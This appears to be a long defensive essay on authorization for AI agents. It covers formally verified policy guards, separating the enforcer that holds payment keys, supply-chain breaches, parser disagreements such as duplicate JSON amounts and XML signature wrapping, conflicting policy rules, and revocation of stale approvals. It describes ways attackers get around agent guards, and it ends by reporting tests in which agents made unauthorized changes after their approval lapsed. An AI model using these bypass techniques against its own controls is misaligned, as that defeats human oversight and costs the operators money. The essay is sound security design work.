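Mathematical proof can remove some errors from an honest policy layer. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote agent policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. Their rules are of three kinds. A permit makes an action possible, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks the action. The program combines them as follows:

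```
allow  ⇔  at least one permit holds
          and every requirement holds
          and no forbid applies
          and no rule produced an error
```

Some rules depend on past events, such as one that requires the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of these rules separately, in temporal logic, and proved that the program's answer matches that definition for every possible history. A proof checker verifies the proofs when the policy is built, so they add no delay to individual calls.

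Suppose the rules cap refunds at the price paid. The proof then guarantees that no bug in how the program evaluates or combines its rules will let Ana's 150-euro refund through. It doesn't establish that the shop wrote this rule, that the order database correctly reports 80 euros, or that every payment passes through the check. Sankar and colleagues state all three limits.

Their tests show that a guard can enforce its rules correctly and still block calls that the written policy allows. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and turned the enforceable parts of its written policies into 45 rules. A language model helped draft the rules, and people corrected them. Without the guard, agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbade, and with it they executed none. But two of the rules were stricter than the written policy and accounted for 164 of the stopped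 calls. The proofs hold for these two rules too.

The guard also let some policy violations through. A second language model, which judged whether each conversation had broken the written policy, flagged 9.7% of the unguarded conversations and 6.5% of those in which the guard explained its refusals. Sankar and colleagues audited the 88 guarded conversations it flagged. Some involved requirements missing from the formal rules, some depended on false records of a customer's consent, and in others the judge was wrong.

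On a second benchmark, DTap, an overly strict policy prevented many ordinary tasks as well as attacks. The guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents had permission only to read data, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success did not fall on the telecom tasks, which rarely require changing data.

Sankar and colleagues can also search for a small change that makes a refused call acceptable, and prove that the rules allow the result. They found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument. In 64 of those cases, the change sent a refund to the order's original payment method. Ana's shop would want that change, but the search found it only because someone had written the rule correctly. With a wrong rule, the search could return the wrong account along with a valid proof.

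None of these proofs protects against an attacker who replaces the program, because they apply only to the code that Sankar and colleagues verified.

### The last point before the money moves

The enforcer holds the payment key, so an attacker who controls the enforcer can send 80 euros, or 8,000, without the policy layer's approval. Ma and Schmid write that authorization then "fails completely". The attacker may also obtain protected data, because SecureClaw's executor turns references back into real values just before it acts.

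The agent software is the component most exposed to hostile text, and many agents can run commands on their own machine. If the enforcer runs on that machine under the same account, an attacker who takes over the agent software may be able to read the payment key or replace the enforcer's program, and the trust boundary would then provide no separation. Running the enforcer on a separate machine doesn't help if the agent software has its own copy of the key.

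*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to agents that operate door locks and other devices. Some of these agents rewrite their own instructions to become more efficient. The guard therefore runs outside the model, and its policy is stored where the rewriting software cannot change it.

Microsoft's experience suggests that separation has to be maintained. The company kept its signing system on an isolated network, away from the email and web browsing that attackers often use to break in. If its leading hypothesis is right, the signing key still left that network by mistake. An enforcer's key can end up in crash files, logs and backups in much the same way.

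The shop also has to close every other route to the payment service. Removing `issue_refund` from the list of tools shown to the model is not enough because software can still call a tool that the model doesn't see, as Millstone and colleagues point out. The shop can test for open routes by switching the enforcer off and trying to issue refunds from every machine that might be able to. If a refund succeeds, that route bypasses the policy.

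An enforcer that serves many tools holds many keys, which makes it a better target. LiteLLM is a gateway that companies use to reach many language models, so it often holds keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of it appeared on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) describes a series of such attacks on developers' tools, in which TeamPCP took cloud access tokens and other secrets. WaterISAC's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* (2026) lists LiteLLM among the tools the group modified.

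LiteLLM believed the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner in its build process, according to the statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Customers who ran the official packaged proxy were not affected, because that package pinned its components to specific versions and did not fetch the malicious release. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company then released a clean version through a rebuilt process with isolated environments.

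In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman attributes the success of the LiteLLM attack to the concentration of long-lived credentials in one place. That explains why LiteLLM was worth attacking and why a breach could do so much harm, but the attackers got in through the build process. Hartman also gives an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities, which may cover the attackers' whole campaign rather than LiteLLM alone.

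Hartman's remedy is a credential broker with two parts. One decides on each request but has no access to credentials. The other holds the credentials and issues short-lived tokens only when it receives a signed approval from the first. An agent that needs to read measurements might get a 60-second read-only token, so an attacker who takes over the agent at that moment gains very little.

Hartman correctly says that breaching one part of the broker does not give an attacker the other part's power, but this protection is more limited than it sounds. An attacker who controls the part that makes decisions can sign an approval, and the other part will accept it. The attacker then still needs an agent that can use the token, because the broker ties each token to one agent's cryptographic identity. An attacker who controls the part that holds the credentials needs no approval, because only that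 part's own uncompromised software requires one. The broker protects well against a hostile agent, but the part that holds the credentials remains as critical as before.

The broker also plants fake credentials among the real ones. No legitimate program has a reason to use them, so any use is strong evidence of a break-in, and the broker can then cancel all of the affected agent's credentials. If the shop had put a fake payment key beside the real one, a thief who tried both would have set off an alarm.

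### Ceilings that the policy layer cannot raise

The shop can limit the damage from a malicious approval by giving the enforcer a few fixed limits of its own. If the manager may refund up to 1,000 euros and nobody may refund more, the enforcer can refuse any larger refund, even if the policy layer approves it.

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. At one refund per second, an attacker could take 600,000 euros in ten minutes without exceeding 1,000 euros at a time. The enforcer therefore also needs a ceiling on the day's total, which means that it has to keep a running count. If each enforcer counts separately, the most the shop can lose is:

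loss ≤ number of enforcers × daily ceiling × days until discovery

With one enforcer and a daily ceiling of 5,000 euros, an attacker who goes unnoticed for six weeks can take at most 210,000 euros. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least that long. A lower ceiling would reduce the loss but would also block legitimate refunds on a busy day after a sale. Ceilings don't stop an attacker from sending smaller amounts to the wrong account, and they no longer apply if the attacker controls the enforcer.

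A more general version lets one policy narrow another but never widen it. In the design of Millstone and colleagues, the data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy can restrict a particular agent further. The stricter limit always applies. If the owner allows refunds up to 200 euros, an agent policy with a limit of 50 lowers the maximum to 50, while one with a limit of 500 leaves it at 200. An item is permitted only if both policies allow it, and a refusal from either is final. Millstone and colleagues prove that the agent's policy can never enlarge the owner's grant and that the order in which the program applies matching rules doesn't affect the result.

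This protects the owner from a careless or overambitious agent builder. It doesn't protect against a compromised policy layer, because a single proxy evaluates both policies, and Millstone and colleagues exclude a compromised proxy and malicious policy authors. The shop could adapt the idea by keeping the owner's limits in the enforcer and allowing the remote policy layer only to narrow them. An attacker in the policy layer then couldn't approve anything beyond those limits.

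The enforcer's local limit should be a ceiling that rarely changes, such as the largest refund the shop would ever make, rather than a copy of a policy rule. If the enforcer also held Ana's 200-euro limit, somebody would forget to update it and the two copies would drift apart. The shop created a policy layer precisely to avoid hunting for rules in forty places. With a 1,000-euro ceiling in the enforcer, the manager can raise Ana's limit from 200 to 300 euros without changing the ceiling.

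The policy and the ceiling will still drift apart somewhat, but the effects are tolerable. If the policy comes to allow more than the ceiling, the enforcer refuses legitimate refunds, and complaints reveal the mismatch. If the policy becomes much stricter than the ceiling, normal operation is unaffected, but a breach could cost more than necessary. That case is harder to notice, so the shop should review its ceilings on a schedule.

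Software can catch the first kind of drift before it causes a refusal. Zhan and colleagues accept an automated policy update only if it allows nothing that the current policy forbids. An update may shorten a time window, remove an entry from a list of permitted values or add a reason to refuse. Anything looser needs the owner's approval. In tests, the check blocked all 12 loosened policies that language models produced, an encouraging result from a small sample. The shop could run a similar check of its policy against its ceilings whenever it changes a rule. If the new rules allow a refund that the ceiling forbids, a person has to decide which is wrong.

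The ceilings need their own route for changes. If the policy layer can update them remotely, whoever takes over that layer can raise them first. AWS's advice to keep payment thresholds in the policy engine suits Ana's limit but not a ceiling, which is useful because it is hard to change. For the same reason, the shop should have very few ceilings and reserve them for actions it cannot undo. If it set ten ceilings for each of its forty tools, it would have built a second policy, and the objection would be correct.

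### Several approvers and a check at the payment service

The shop could also require more than one approval. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) does this for agents that change cloud systems, using a panel of language models from different families and with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each model signs its vote on the exact proposed change, and a gate carries out the change only if enough valid votes support it. In tests based on 500 scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. These results exclude ambiguous scenarios. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk.

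The figure for a single model is plausible. When Zhan and colleagues used one language model to check requests to unlock a door, it accepted 18% of the unauthorized ones and, in the worst configuration, refused 40% of the legitimate ones.

He and Yu's result mainly concerns misjudgement. Having several approvers also helps against a break-in if they run on separate machines with separate keys, because the attacker then has to compromise enough of them to win the vote. The gate that counts the votes is still a single point of failure, and He and Yu assume that it and the keys are secure. The approvers also need separate ways of viewing the request, which Bybit's signers lacked because they relied on the same interface, even though they had separate keys.

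Adding a machine to the policy engine doesn't always add an independent check. SecureClaw has an optional version that divides the engine between two evaluators so that neither learns the whole request. Ma and Schmid warn that one malicious evaluator can corrupt the result even if the other is honest. The split protects privacy, but it also lets an attacker corrupt authorization by compromising either evaluator.

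Of these remedies, only a final check at the payment service still works after an attacker captures the enforcer. If the service refuses to refund more than the original charge or to pay any account other than the one charged, it would stop both the 150-euro refund and the redirected payment, because it has its own record of the 80-euro charge.

In both the Microsoft and Bybit cases, the resource's final check covered only signatures. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler contract that could only transfer funds. This would have ruled out the operation the thieves used and made requests easier to read. The thieves might still have been able to disguise a transfer to their own address. To prevent that, Bybit would have needed something like Rivas and colleagues' other proposal, an internal service that checks each transaction against preset rules.

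The payment service also has limited information. Every refund request arrives under the enforcer's credential, so the service cannot distinguish Ana's request from Ben's, and it has no record of whether the customer returned the goods from order 4502.

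## When the two sides read the same request differently

A digest can prove that the policy layer and the enforcer received the same bytes, but not that they interpreted those bytes as the same refund. Each side parses the bytes into an order number, an amount and an account. If their parsing differs, the policy layer can approve one refund while the enforcer pays another. This can happen without anyone stealing a key, forging an approval or altering the request in transit.

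Suppose a request arrives as a string of bytes, b. Let R(b) be the request that the remote policy layer reads in those bytes. Let L(b) be the request that the local enforcer carries out, including any defaults that the tool fills in. An *interpretive disagreement* exists when R(b) and L(b) differ. It is dangerous when, for the same principal at the same moment,

```
policy(R(b)) = allow   and   policy(L(b)) = deny
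```

The policy layer evaluates only R(b), so its log shows nothing wrong.

Other disagreements do less harm. If the policy layer reads a 60-euro refund for order 4471 and the enforcer pays 80, the shop has a false record, but the rules allow both amounts. If the policy layer reads 150 euros and the enforcer would have paid 80, the shop refuses a refund it should have made.

An agent system is at risk even if dangerous requests are so odd that none turns up in years of ordinary traffic. The agent software writes the bytes and sits on the untrusted side of the boundary, so an attacker who controls it needs to find only one such request.

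### An amount given twice

Here is a refund request in which the amount appears twice:

```
{"order": 4471, "amount": 80, "amount": 150, "account": "A17"}
```

Suppose the policy layer's parser keeps the first value of a repeated field and the enforcer's parser keeps the last. Then R(b) is a refund of 80 euros, the amount the customer paid, and the policy layer allows it. L(b) is a refund of 150 euros, which the policy layer would have refused, but the enforcer has an approval and pays it.

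Both parsers are working normally. The JSON standard advises against repeating a name but doesn't forbid it, and parsers handle the repetition differently. The request needn't come from an attacker, because code that corrects an amount by adding a field instead of replacing the old one would produce the same bytes.

The enforcer's other checks don't catch the problem. The approval is genuine, fresh and unused, and if it contains a digest of the raw bytes, the digest matches. A form check usually runs on the parsed request, after the parser has discarded one of the amounts. The remaining amount, 150, is a number within the schema's range. A ban on undeclared fields doesn't help, because the schema declares `amount`.

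OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that extends XACML's model beyond XML, requires policy writers to specify how a rule treats repeated values. The rule receives a *bag*, a collection that may contain several values. A rule that requires every amount to be at most 80 refuses this request, while a rule that requires only one amount to be at most 80 allows it. OASIS notes that several values are sometimes an error, as they surely are for a refund. Even a careful rule fails if the program that fills the bag has already dropped a value.

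### Parsers, defaults, names and definitions

Parsers can differ on much more than repeated fields. In version 3.0 of the XACML policy standard, OASIS (2013) lets each implementation choose whether to truncate or round results with more digits than it supports. In an exaggerated case, two products that keep only two decimal places might turn 200.006 euros into 200.00 and 200.01, and so disagree about whether it exceeds Ana's limit. For text, the standard requires every implementation to behave as if it had converted strings to one normal form before comparing them, because Unicode can encode some equivalent characters in several ways.

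Two programs can also parse a message identically but use different parts of it, which makes *XML signature wrapping*, an attack known since the mid-2000s, possible. A signature in an XML document can cover a single element, referenced by an identifier. The verifier checks the element with that identifier, while the application reads its data from the usual place in the document. An attacker with a validly signed message can move the signed element somewhere the application ignores and put a new element in its place. The signature still verifies because the signed element is present and unchanged, but the application acts on the unsigned one. Stronger cryptography would not prevent this, because the verifier has to pass on the element it verified, not just a yes or no about the whole document.

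Missing fields cause trouble when the two sides interpret them differently. Suppose the shop makes `amount` optional, and the payment service treats a missing amount as the full price. The policy lets Ana make a refund unless the amount is above 200 euros. A call with no amount doesn't trigger that exception, so the policy layer allows it, and the payment service refunds a 900-euro order in full.

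In XACML, the policy writer decides what happens when a value is missing. If the policy marks the value as required, its absence produces "Indeterminate", meaning that the policy layer cannot decide. Otherwise the rule receives an empty bag of values, and a prohibition on large amounts does not apply. OASIS warns about such "permit unless" rules, giving the example of a rule that admits people unless they are a credit risk, applied by a policy layer that has no information about who is a credit risk.

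Names can fail in a similar way. Say the shop blocks refunds to a suspicious account by listing its number. If a call gives the same number with spaces in it, the policy layer finds no match on the list, while the payment service strips the spaces and pays. OASIS describes this trap for web addresses, where percent signs and `/../` offer several ways to write one path. It recommends refusing whenever no policy matches a request. That default wouldn't rescue the blocklist, because Ana's general permission still matches. The shop's rule that only the account that paid may receive the refund is safer, because an oddly written number fails to match and the refund doesn't go out. (A name may also point to something new because a record changed after the decision, but that is a problem of stale state and not of interpretation.)

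A policy can become outdated when the tool changes, even if every parser agrees. The payment company might add an optional field, `goodwill`, for a credit on top of the refund. The shop wrote its rules before the field existed, so they compare only `amount` with the price. A call with an amount of 80 and a goodwill credit of 500 would pass these rules. If the enforcer takes the tool's schema from the payment company's server, it may start accepting the new field automatically, without any change to the rules.

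### Twenty-one inputs and twenty values

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The crashes happened because one program had checked the update against a description that didn't match the program that ran it. No attacker or AI agent was involved.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a case in which two parts of a system differed on the number of inputs. The company's sensor, which runs on customers' machines, receives new detection rules from the cloud so that it can respond to new threats without code changes. A Content Validator checks the rules before release, and a Content Interpreter in the sensor applies them. In February 2024, the company added a type of rule for attacks that abuse communication between Windows processes. The definitions file gave this type 21 inputs, but the sensor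 code supplied only 20.

The mismatch went unnoticed for about five months. Every rule of this type, including those in the 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard for the 21st input, so the interpreter never needed its value. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value there. The validator relied on the definitions file and accepted the rule. The interpreter then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and the out-of-bounds read crashed the system.

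In the notation above, the validator accepted R(b), a rule about 21 inputs, and should have rejected L(b), the same rule applied to 20. The parallel with authorization is imperfect, because the validator checked whether content was fit to run rather than whether anyone had the right to run it, and the result was an outage rather than an unauthorized action. But the error survived testing the same way it would in an agent system, because several successful releases provided no evidence about a field that nobody had used.

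CrowdStrike made repairs on both sides. The build process now checks the number of inputs that each rule type provides, and the tests put a specific value in every field. The validator now rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies, and the company releases new rules in stages. The interpreter now checks that the list is as long as the rule expects, and does not read past its end. This bounds check is the most useful model for a split system, because it works even if every earlier check relied on the wrong description. The shop's enforcer should likewise check each call against the definition that the payment tool is actually using.

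### Running exactly what the policy layer checked

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that the permission checks in coding agents and the shells that run their commands can interpret the same command differently. Li's design rule is to execute the exact representation that the policy checked, without parsing it again.

For the refund, the policy layer would parse the agent's bytes once and read the amount as 80 euros. It would then write order 4471, 80 euros and account A17 in a new, rigid encoding that contains every field exactly once, and sign it. The enforcer pays from that encoding and never parses the agent's original bytes, so it doesn't matter how its parser would have handled a repeated field. The enforcer should also write the message to the payment service from the same values, because forwarding the agent's bytes would add another parser that might read them differently.

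The drawback is that the enforcer no longer reads the agent's request itself. If a bug in the policy layer turns 80 euros into 60 before it applies the rules, the enforcer pays 60. The customer gets the wrong amount, but it is at least the amount the policy layer evaluated.

With a canonical form, both sides read the original bytes, convert them to the agreed encoding and compare digests. If the policy side keeps 80 and the enforcer keeps 150, the digests differ and the enforcer refuses the refund instead of making a wrong payment. The method can still fail if both sides convert the request in the same way but the enforcer then forwards the original bytes to a payment service that reads them differently. Ma and Schmid exclude this case by assuming that equal encodings have equal effects.

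Converting a request involves interpreting it. Fatmi gives three versions of an email request that Faramesh reduces to the same bytes and therefore the same hash. One lists the fields in a different order. Another has an extra space at the end of the message and an extra field with an empty value, and the conversion drops both. This is harmless in an email that says "ok", but a trailing space can be part of a password, and some programs take an explicit empty value as an instruction to delete a setting. If the conversion discards something that affects what the tool does, an approval for one request also fits a different one, unless the tool receives the converted version.

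OASIS wants a canonical form for another reason, which is to avoid rewriting the same policy for mail systems, web servers and gateways that all format their requests differently. A separate component therefore translates every request for the policy layer. This makes rules easier to write, but translation mistakes can go unnoticed if the enforcer still acts on the original request.

### Strict parsing, version numbers and a single source

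The shop can also refuse anything ambiguous. If the policy layer and the enforcer both reject repeated, unknown and missing fields, they are much less likely to read a request differently. They must check for repeated fields during parsing, because the parsed result may no longer contain the duplicates. The drawback is that when the payment company adds a field and the agent starts using it, refunds stop until somebody updates the schema. For payments that pause is useful, provided that whoever updates the schema also rereads the rules. Strict parsing does little to catch different spellings of the same name, since an account number with spaces may be valid text unless the schema fixes its format.

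Version numbers help deal with changes to definitions. In Ma and Schmid's design, the digest can cover the schema version as well as the policy version. Fatmi's approvals contain the policy version and a hash of the system's state, and in tests none of 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy version succeeded. A version number works only if whoever changes the tool also updates the number. A hash of the tool's definition is safer because it changes whenever the text does. But the hash stays the same if the payment company changes what the tool does without changing its definition.

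The rules can also differ between layers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, propose writing the policy once and compiling it for every layer. Their compiler takes one file and generates rules for the agent software, the checks on tool calls, the network and the gateway that chooses a model. One of their examples is a detector for attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. If three teams keep separate copies of its threshold and an administrator lowers it from 0.8 to 0.75, the change may reach two copies and miss the third. With a single source, recompiling updates all three. Each generated file also contains a hash of the source, so software can detect an outdated copy.

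The compiler also checks its outputs against each other, so it can catch a tool that the agent's configuration allows but the network rules block. People easily miss this conflict when they write the two files separately. Similarly, CrowdStrike might have avoided its mismatch if the definitions file and the sensor code had taken the number of inputs from the same place.

Chen and colleagues call their work a position paper, and only the part that chooses models is in production. The rest is still at the prototype stage, and the checks on tool calls have not yet run inside a live protocol server. The language has no stored state, so it couldn't keep a running total of the day's refunds. The layers also don't match perfectly, because the construct that prevents competing detectors from firing together has no counterpart in one of the two agent platforms Chen and colleagues tried. And because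 the layers share a single source, a wrong rule there reaches all of them at once.

The larger limitation is that each check must still extract its text from a message before applying the rules, so two checks with identical rules can disagree about a repeated amount.

| Remedy | Repeated amount | Missing amount | Account number with spaces | New `goodwill` field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical form on both sides | Caught, if the tool receives the canonical form | Caught, if the form writes out the default | Caught, if the form fixes how to write accounts | Not caught if both sides accept the field |
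| Enforcer runs the policy layer's encoding | Caught | Caught, if the encoding requires an amount | Caught, if the policy layer rewrites the number before checking it | Caught, if the encoding has no place for it |
| Strict rejection | Caught, if the check runs during parsing | Caught, if the schema requires an amount | Caught only by a fixed format | Caught until the schema changes |
| Version or hash of the definition | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
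| One source for all rules | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught unless someone updates the source |

The shop would do best to combine three of these. The policy layer parses the request strictly to determine what the agent asked for, then sends the enforcer its own encoding of that reading. The shop also keeps a hash of the tool's definition and reviews its rules when the hash changes. A single source is worth the effort mainly for an organization with many layers and several teams.

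### Conflicting rules and conditions the enforcer cannot meet

Even when both sides agree about the request, the policy layer's rules may conflict. Say one rule allows Ana to refund up to 200 euros and another forbids refunds to accounts under investigation. A refund of 80 euros to such an account matches both. In XACML, the policy's author settles this in advance by choosing a *combining algorithm*. OASIS gives three common ones:

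- *Deny-overrides*: a single refusal decides the outcome, so the shop keeps the money.
- *Permit-overrides*: a single permission decides it, so the shop pays.
- *First-applicable*: the first rule on the list that applies to the request decides, so the outcome depends on their order.

An older algorithm, only-one-applicable, treated multiple matching policies as an error. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, a 2024 draft, removes that algorithm.

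The rules alone therefore don't determine the decision. If the shop copies its rules to a second policy engine and picks a different algorithm there, the two engines can return opposite decisions even when they read the request identically. In Cedar, `forbid` always wins, so there is no algorithm to choose.

The enforcer can also misread the answer. A decision in XACML may come with an *obligation*, something the enforcer must do along with it. For example, the shop might allow a refund on condition that the enforcer emails the customer a receipt. The enforcer may then pay the refund only if it understands the obligation and can and will carry it out. It may ignore *advice*, the optional counterpart. An enforcer that checks only for "Permit" treats a conditional permission as unconditional.

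Besides Permit and Deny, the policy layer can answer NotApplicable, when no policy matches the request, or Indeterminate, when it cannot decide. OASIS defines three types of enforcer, which treat these answers differently:

| Answer | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Permit, with an obligation the enforcer can't meet | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
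| Deny | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Deny, with an obligation the enforcer can't meet | Unclear | Refuse | Allow |
| NotApplicable or Indeterminate | Undefined | Refuse | Allow |

Suppose the policy layer forbids a refund and adds an obligation to alert the manager. If a permit-biased enforcer can't send alerts, the standard, taken literally, requires it to pay the refund. The permit-biased type contradicts the standard's own security notes, which say that an enforcer must refuse unless it receives an explicit Permit. Only the deny-biased type makes sense for payments.

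The combining algorithm also affects which obligations reach the enforcer. The policy layer returns only those attached to rules that it evaluated and that agree with the final decision. If it may evaluate the rules in any order, the same refund request could produce a receipt obligation one day and not the next. OASIS advises choosing an ordered algorithm where this inconsistency is unacceptable.

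When an enforcer refuses a request because it can't meet an obligation, the two sides end up with different records. In OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 exchange on the standard's mailing list, a student asked what the enforcer decides then. The reply was that it acts as if the answer had been Deny, but the decision remains Permit, and the policy layer has no way to detect that the enforcer couldn't comply. The enforcer therefore has to report its own refusals as well as failed payments.

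## When the decision is out of date or cannot be obtained

Suppose the policy layer approves Ana's 80-euro refund for order 4471, and the enforcer pays it five seconds later. Even if the approval is genuine, nobody has tampered with the request, and both components read it the same way, the payment can be wrong because something changed in those five seconds. The manager may have withdrawn Ana's permission to issue refunds, or changed the policy to limit everyone to 50 euros. The order itself may also have changed because a colleague refunded it by phone.

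*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) calls this the problem of temporal validity and notes that it can occur without an attacker, as when a change in a team's membership spreads too slowly. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports examples in released software. Of 17 fixed security flaws in three agent products, five involved an approval that stayed in force after something changed. In one, a user approved a script whose contents then changed before it ran. In another, the owner tightened the policy while an approved action waited in a queue. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product did. Thirteen of the 17 flaws come from one product, so the counts don't show how common such flaws are.

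### Zanzibar and the "new enemy"

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres et al., 2019) describes how Google dealt with a version of this problem for human users. The company's permission system for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services holds more than two trillion access rules and copies them to tens of data centres, so any one copy can lag behind the latest change.

An out-of-date access list can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. In their example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may see a document, then asks Charlie to add new text to it. If the system checks Bob's access against a list from before his removal, he sees text that Alice meant to keep from him.

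A decision can also be out of date because two permission changes took effect in the wrong order. Suppose a manager takes Ana off the refunds team and then raises the team's limit from 200 to 1,000 euros. A copy of the rules that has received only the second change lets Ana refund 1,000 euros. If both changes had only been delayed, she would have kept her 200-euro limit a little longer instead of gaining a higher one she never had.

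Zanzibar prevents both by giving every change a time stamp that respects cause and effect. For the document, it works like this:

1. Alice removes Bob. Zanzibar records the change at time 10.
2. Charlie saves the new text. The document service first asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may do so, and Zanzibar answers from its latest data. The answer includes a token called a *zookie*, which encodes the time, say 12. The service stores the zookie with the text.
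3. Bob opens the document. The service sends the zookie along with its question, so Zanzibar must answer from data at least as recent as time 12. That data includes Bob's removal.

Pang and colleagues decided against answering every check from the latest data. That would be simpler, but it requires slow communication between distant data centres and fails more often. With zookies, most checks can use a nearby copy of the data, and Zanzibar answers 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

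The drawback is that Bob may go on reading the old text for a short while, because a check on the old version may use older data. That is reasonable for text he could already have read, but a poor choice for refunds, where each payment after a revocation is a new loss. Zanzibar uses its latest data to decide whether someone may change content, and an agent's refunds need the same stricter check. Even then, access could be revoked in the brief time between the check and the change, because the service doesn't have to run the check and save the change in a single step.

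### What a cached approval costs

An enforcer can save time by keeping, or *caching*, an approval and reusing it for similar calls. This makes little sense for refunds, which need a fresh approval each time, but it is tempting for an agent that looks up hundreds of orders. Say the agent makes 10 calls a second and the enforcer caches approvals for 60 seconds. If the manager revokes the agent's access just after an approval, the agent can still make

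10 calls per second × 60 seconds = 600 calls.

If the enforcer instead requests a new decision from the policy layer after every 5 calls, the agent can make at most 5 calls on an out-of-date decision. The enforcer then makes two requests a second instead of one a minute. At the 53 milliseconds per decision that Uchibeke measured, this adds about 11 milliseconds to the average call, compared with less than a tenth of a millisecond for the one-minute cache.

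*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, March 2026) derives the general result, starting from an analogy with computer processors. Processors keep local copies of data in memory and need a protocol to detect stale copies, and an approval is likewise a local copy of a permission. The paper gives a bound on the number of calls after revocation for each of four ways an agent's access can end. The numbers in the last column come from a simulated sales agent that made 100 calls per time step.

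| How access ends | Most calls after revocation | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| The authority sends a notice at once | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| The agent asks at intervals | Speed × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| The approval expires | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The approval covers n calls | n | 50 |

To prove the last bound, suppose the agent has used k of its n calls when the revocation happens. It can make at most n − k more calls, and so no more than n, before it must ask for a new approval, which the authority refuses. The bound holds at any speed, because a faster agent only reaches the refusal sooner.

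This assumes that the authority keeps one consistent record of who has access. The calls must also be counted accurately, so in Ana's shop the enforcer counts them, since compromised agent software could misreport its own count. The enforcer must refuse further calls when the count runs out and the authority doesn't answer. The bound applies to each approval separately, so forty agents with five calls each could make 200 calls in total.

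The bound also limits the number of calls, regardless of how much harm each could do. Parakhin notes that an attacker could use the remaining calls for whatever does the most damage, and that revoking access doesn't erase what an agent has already read.

The large gaps in the simulation are weaker evidence than they appear, because they depend on the chosen settings. In the sales scenario, the agent's speed is constant, so the results match the formulas exactly, and the 120-fold gap between 6,000 and 50 calls follows from the chosen lifetime of 60 steps and limit of 50 calls. A second comparison shows a 184-fold gap, but the approval could never expire because its lifetime was 3,000 steps and the simulation ran for only 300. With slower agents, the call limit lost its advantage. In a banking scenario, a limit of 60 calls allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorized calls and a lifetime of 120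 steps allowed 29.9, while immediate notices allowed 14.9.

Slow agents expose the weakness of counting. If an agent makes one call a day, a five-call approval can be five days out of date. An approval with both limits is safer, because it stops at whichever comes first:

calls after revocation ≤ the smaller of n and speed × lifetime

At 10 calls a second, a half-second lifetime allows 5 calls, the same as a five-call limit. If the agent speeds up to 1,000 calls a second, the lifetime allows 500 calls, while the call limit still allows 5. The call limit is therefore better, but Tallam goes too far in reading the analysis as showing that revocation by time is wrong in principle for autonomous agents.

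Asking the authority more often adds overhead. By Parakhin's formula, 2% of calls need an extra exchange when n is 50, and 10% when n is 10.

### Checking at the moment of the effect

Asking before every call still leaves the gap between the answer and the payment. Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, which puts the final check into the same indivisible step as the change itself, so that nothing can happen in between. For a refund, five conditions must hold at that moment:

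- The approval is still in force and covers this refund.
- The facts it relied on are still true, for example that the order record is still at version 7.
- Any earlier step it depends on has finished, such as the warehouse booking in the returned parcel.
- The request is the one the approval names.
- Nobody has cancelled the task or the route by which the request arrived.

Many systems check only the second condition. A web service can refuse a write if the record has changed since the caller last read it, but withdrawing Ana's approval doesn't change the order record, so that check passes.

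The program can also go wrong if it checks all five conditions one at a time. Say the manager approves an 80-euro refund for order 4471 when its record, at version 7, shows two returned items. The warehouse then finds one item missing and corrects the record, which becomes version 8. The manager approves the full refund anyway, this time for version 8, but later withdraws that second approval. Nobody remembers to cancel the first one.

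The enforcer now asks whether an approval is in force, and the first one is. It asks whether an approval names the current version of the order, and the second one does. Both facts are true and current, so the enforcer pays 80 euros. Yet the only approval for the order as it now stands is the one the manager withdrew. The error lies in the order of two words, "some" and "every":

```
correct:  some approval meets every condition
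faulty:   every condition is met by some approval
```

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to label each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and accept only a complete set with the same label. One complete set is enough, so if the manager gives a fresh approval for version 8, the refund goes through even though the old approval for version 7 still exists.

A computer-checked proof shows that every accepted set then includes an approval that is in force and that its owner gave for the current version. The proof assumes that the services issuing the evidence are honest and never reuse a label. Mixed approvals are dangerous in principle, but the danger has so far not been documented in practice. Santos-Grueiro built the mixed-approval cases for the purpose, and none of the 17 product flaws was of this kind.

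### Whether a model notices the change

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice that their approval has lapsed and stop on their own, using five models and tasks in which an approval or another condition changed partway through. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In one version the agent received no signal, in another it received a notice, and in a third it had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agent finished the task with an unauthorized change when nothing blocked it.

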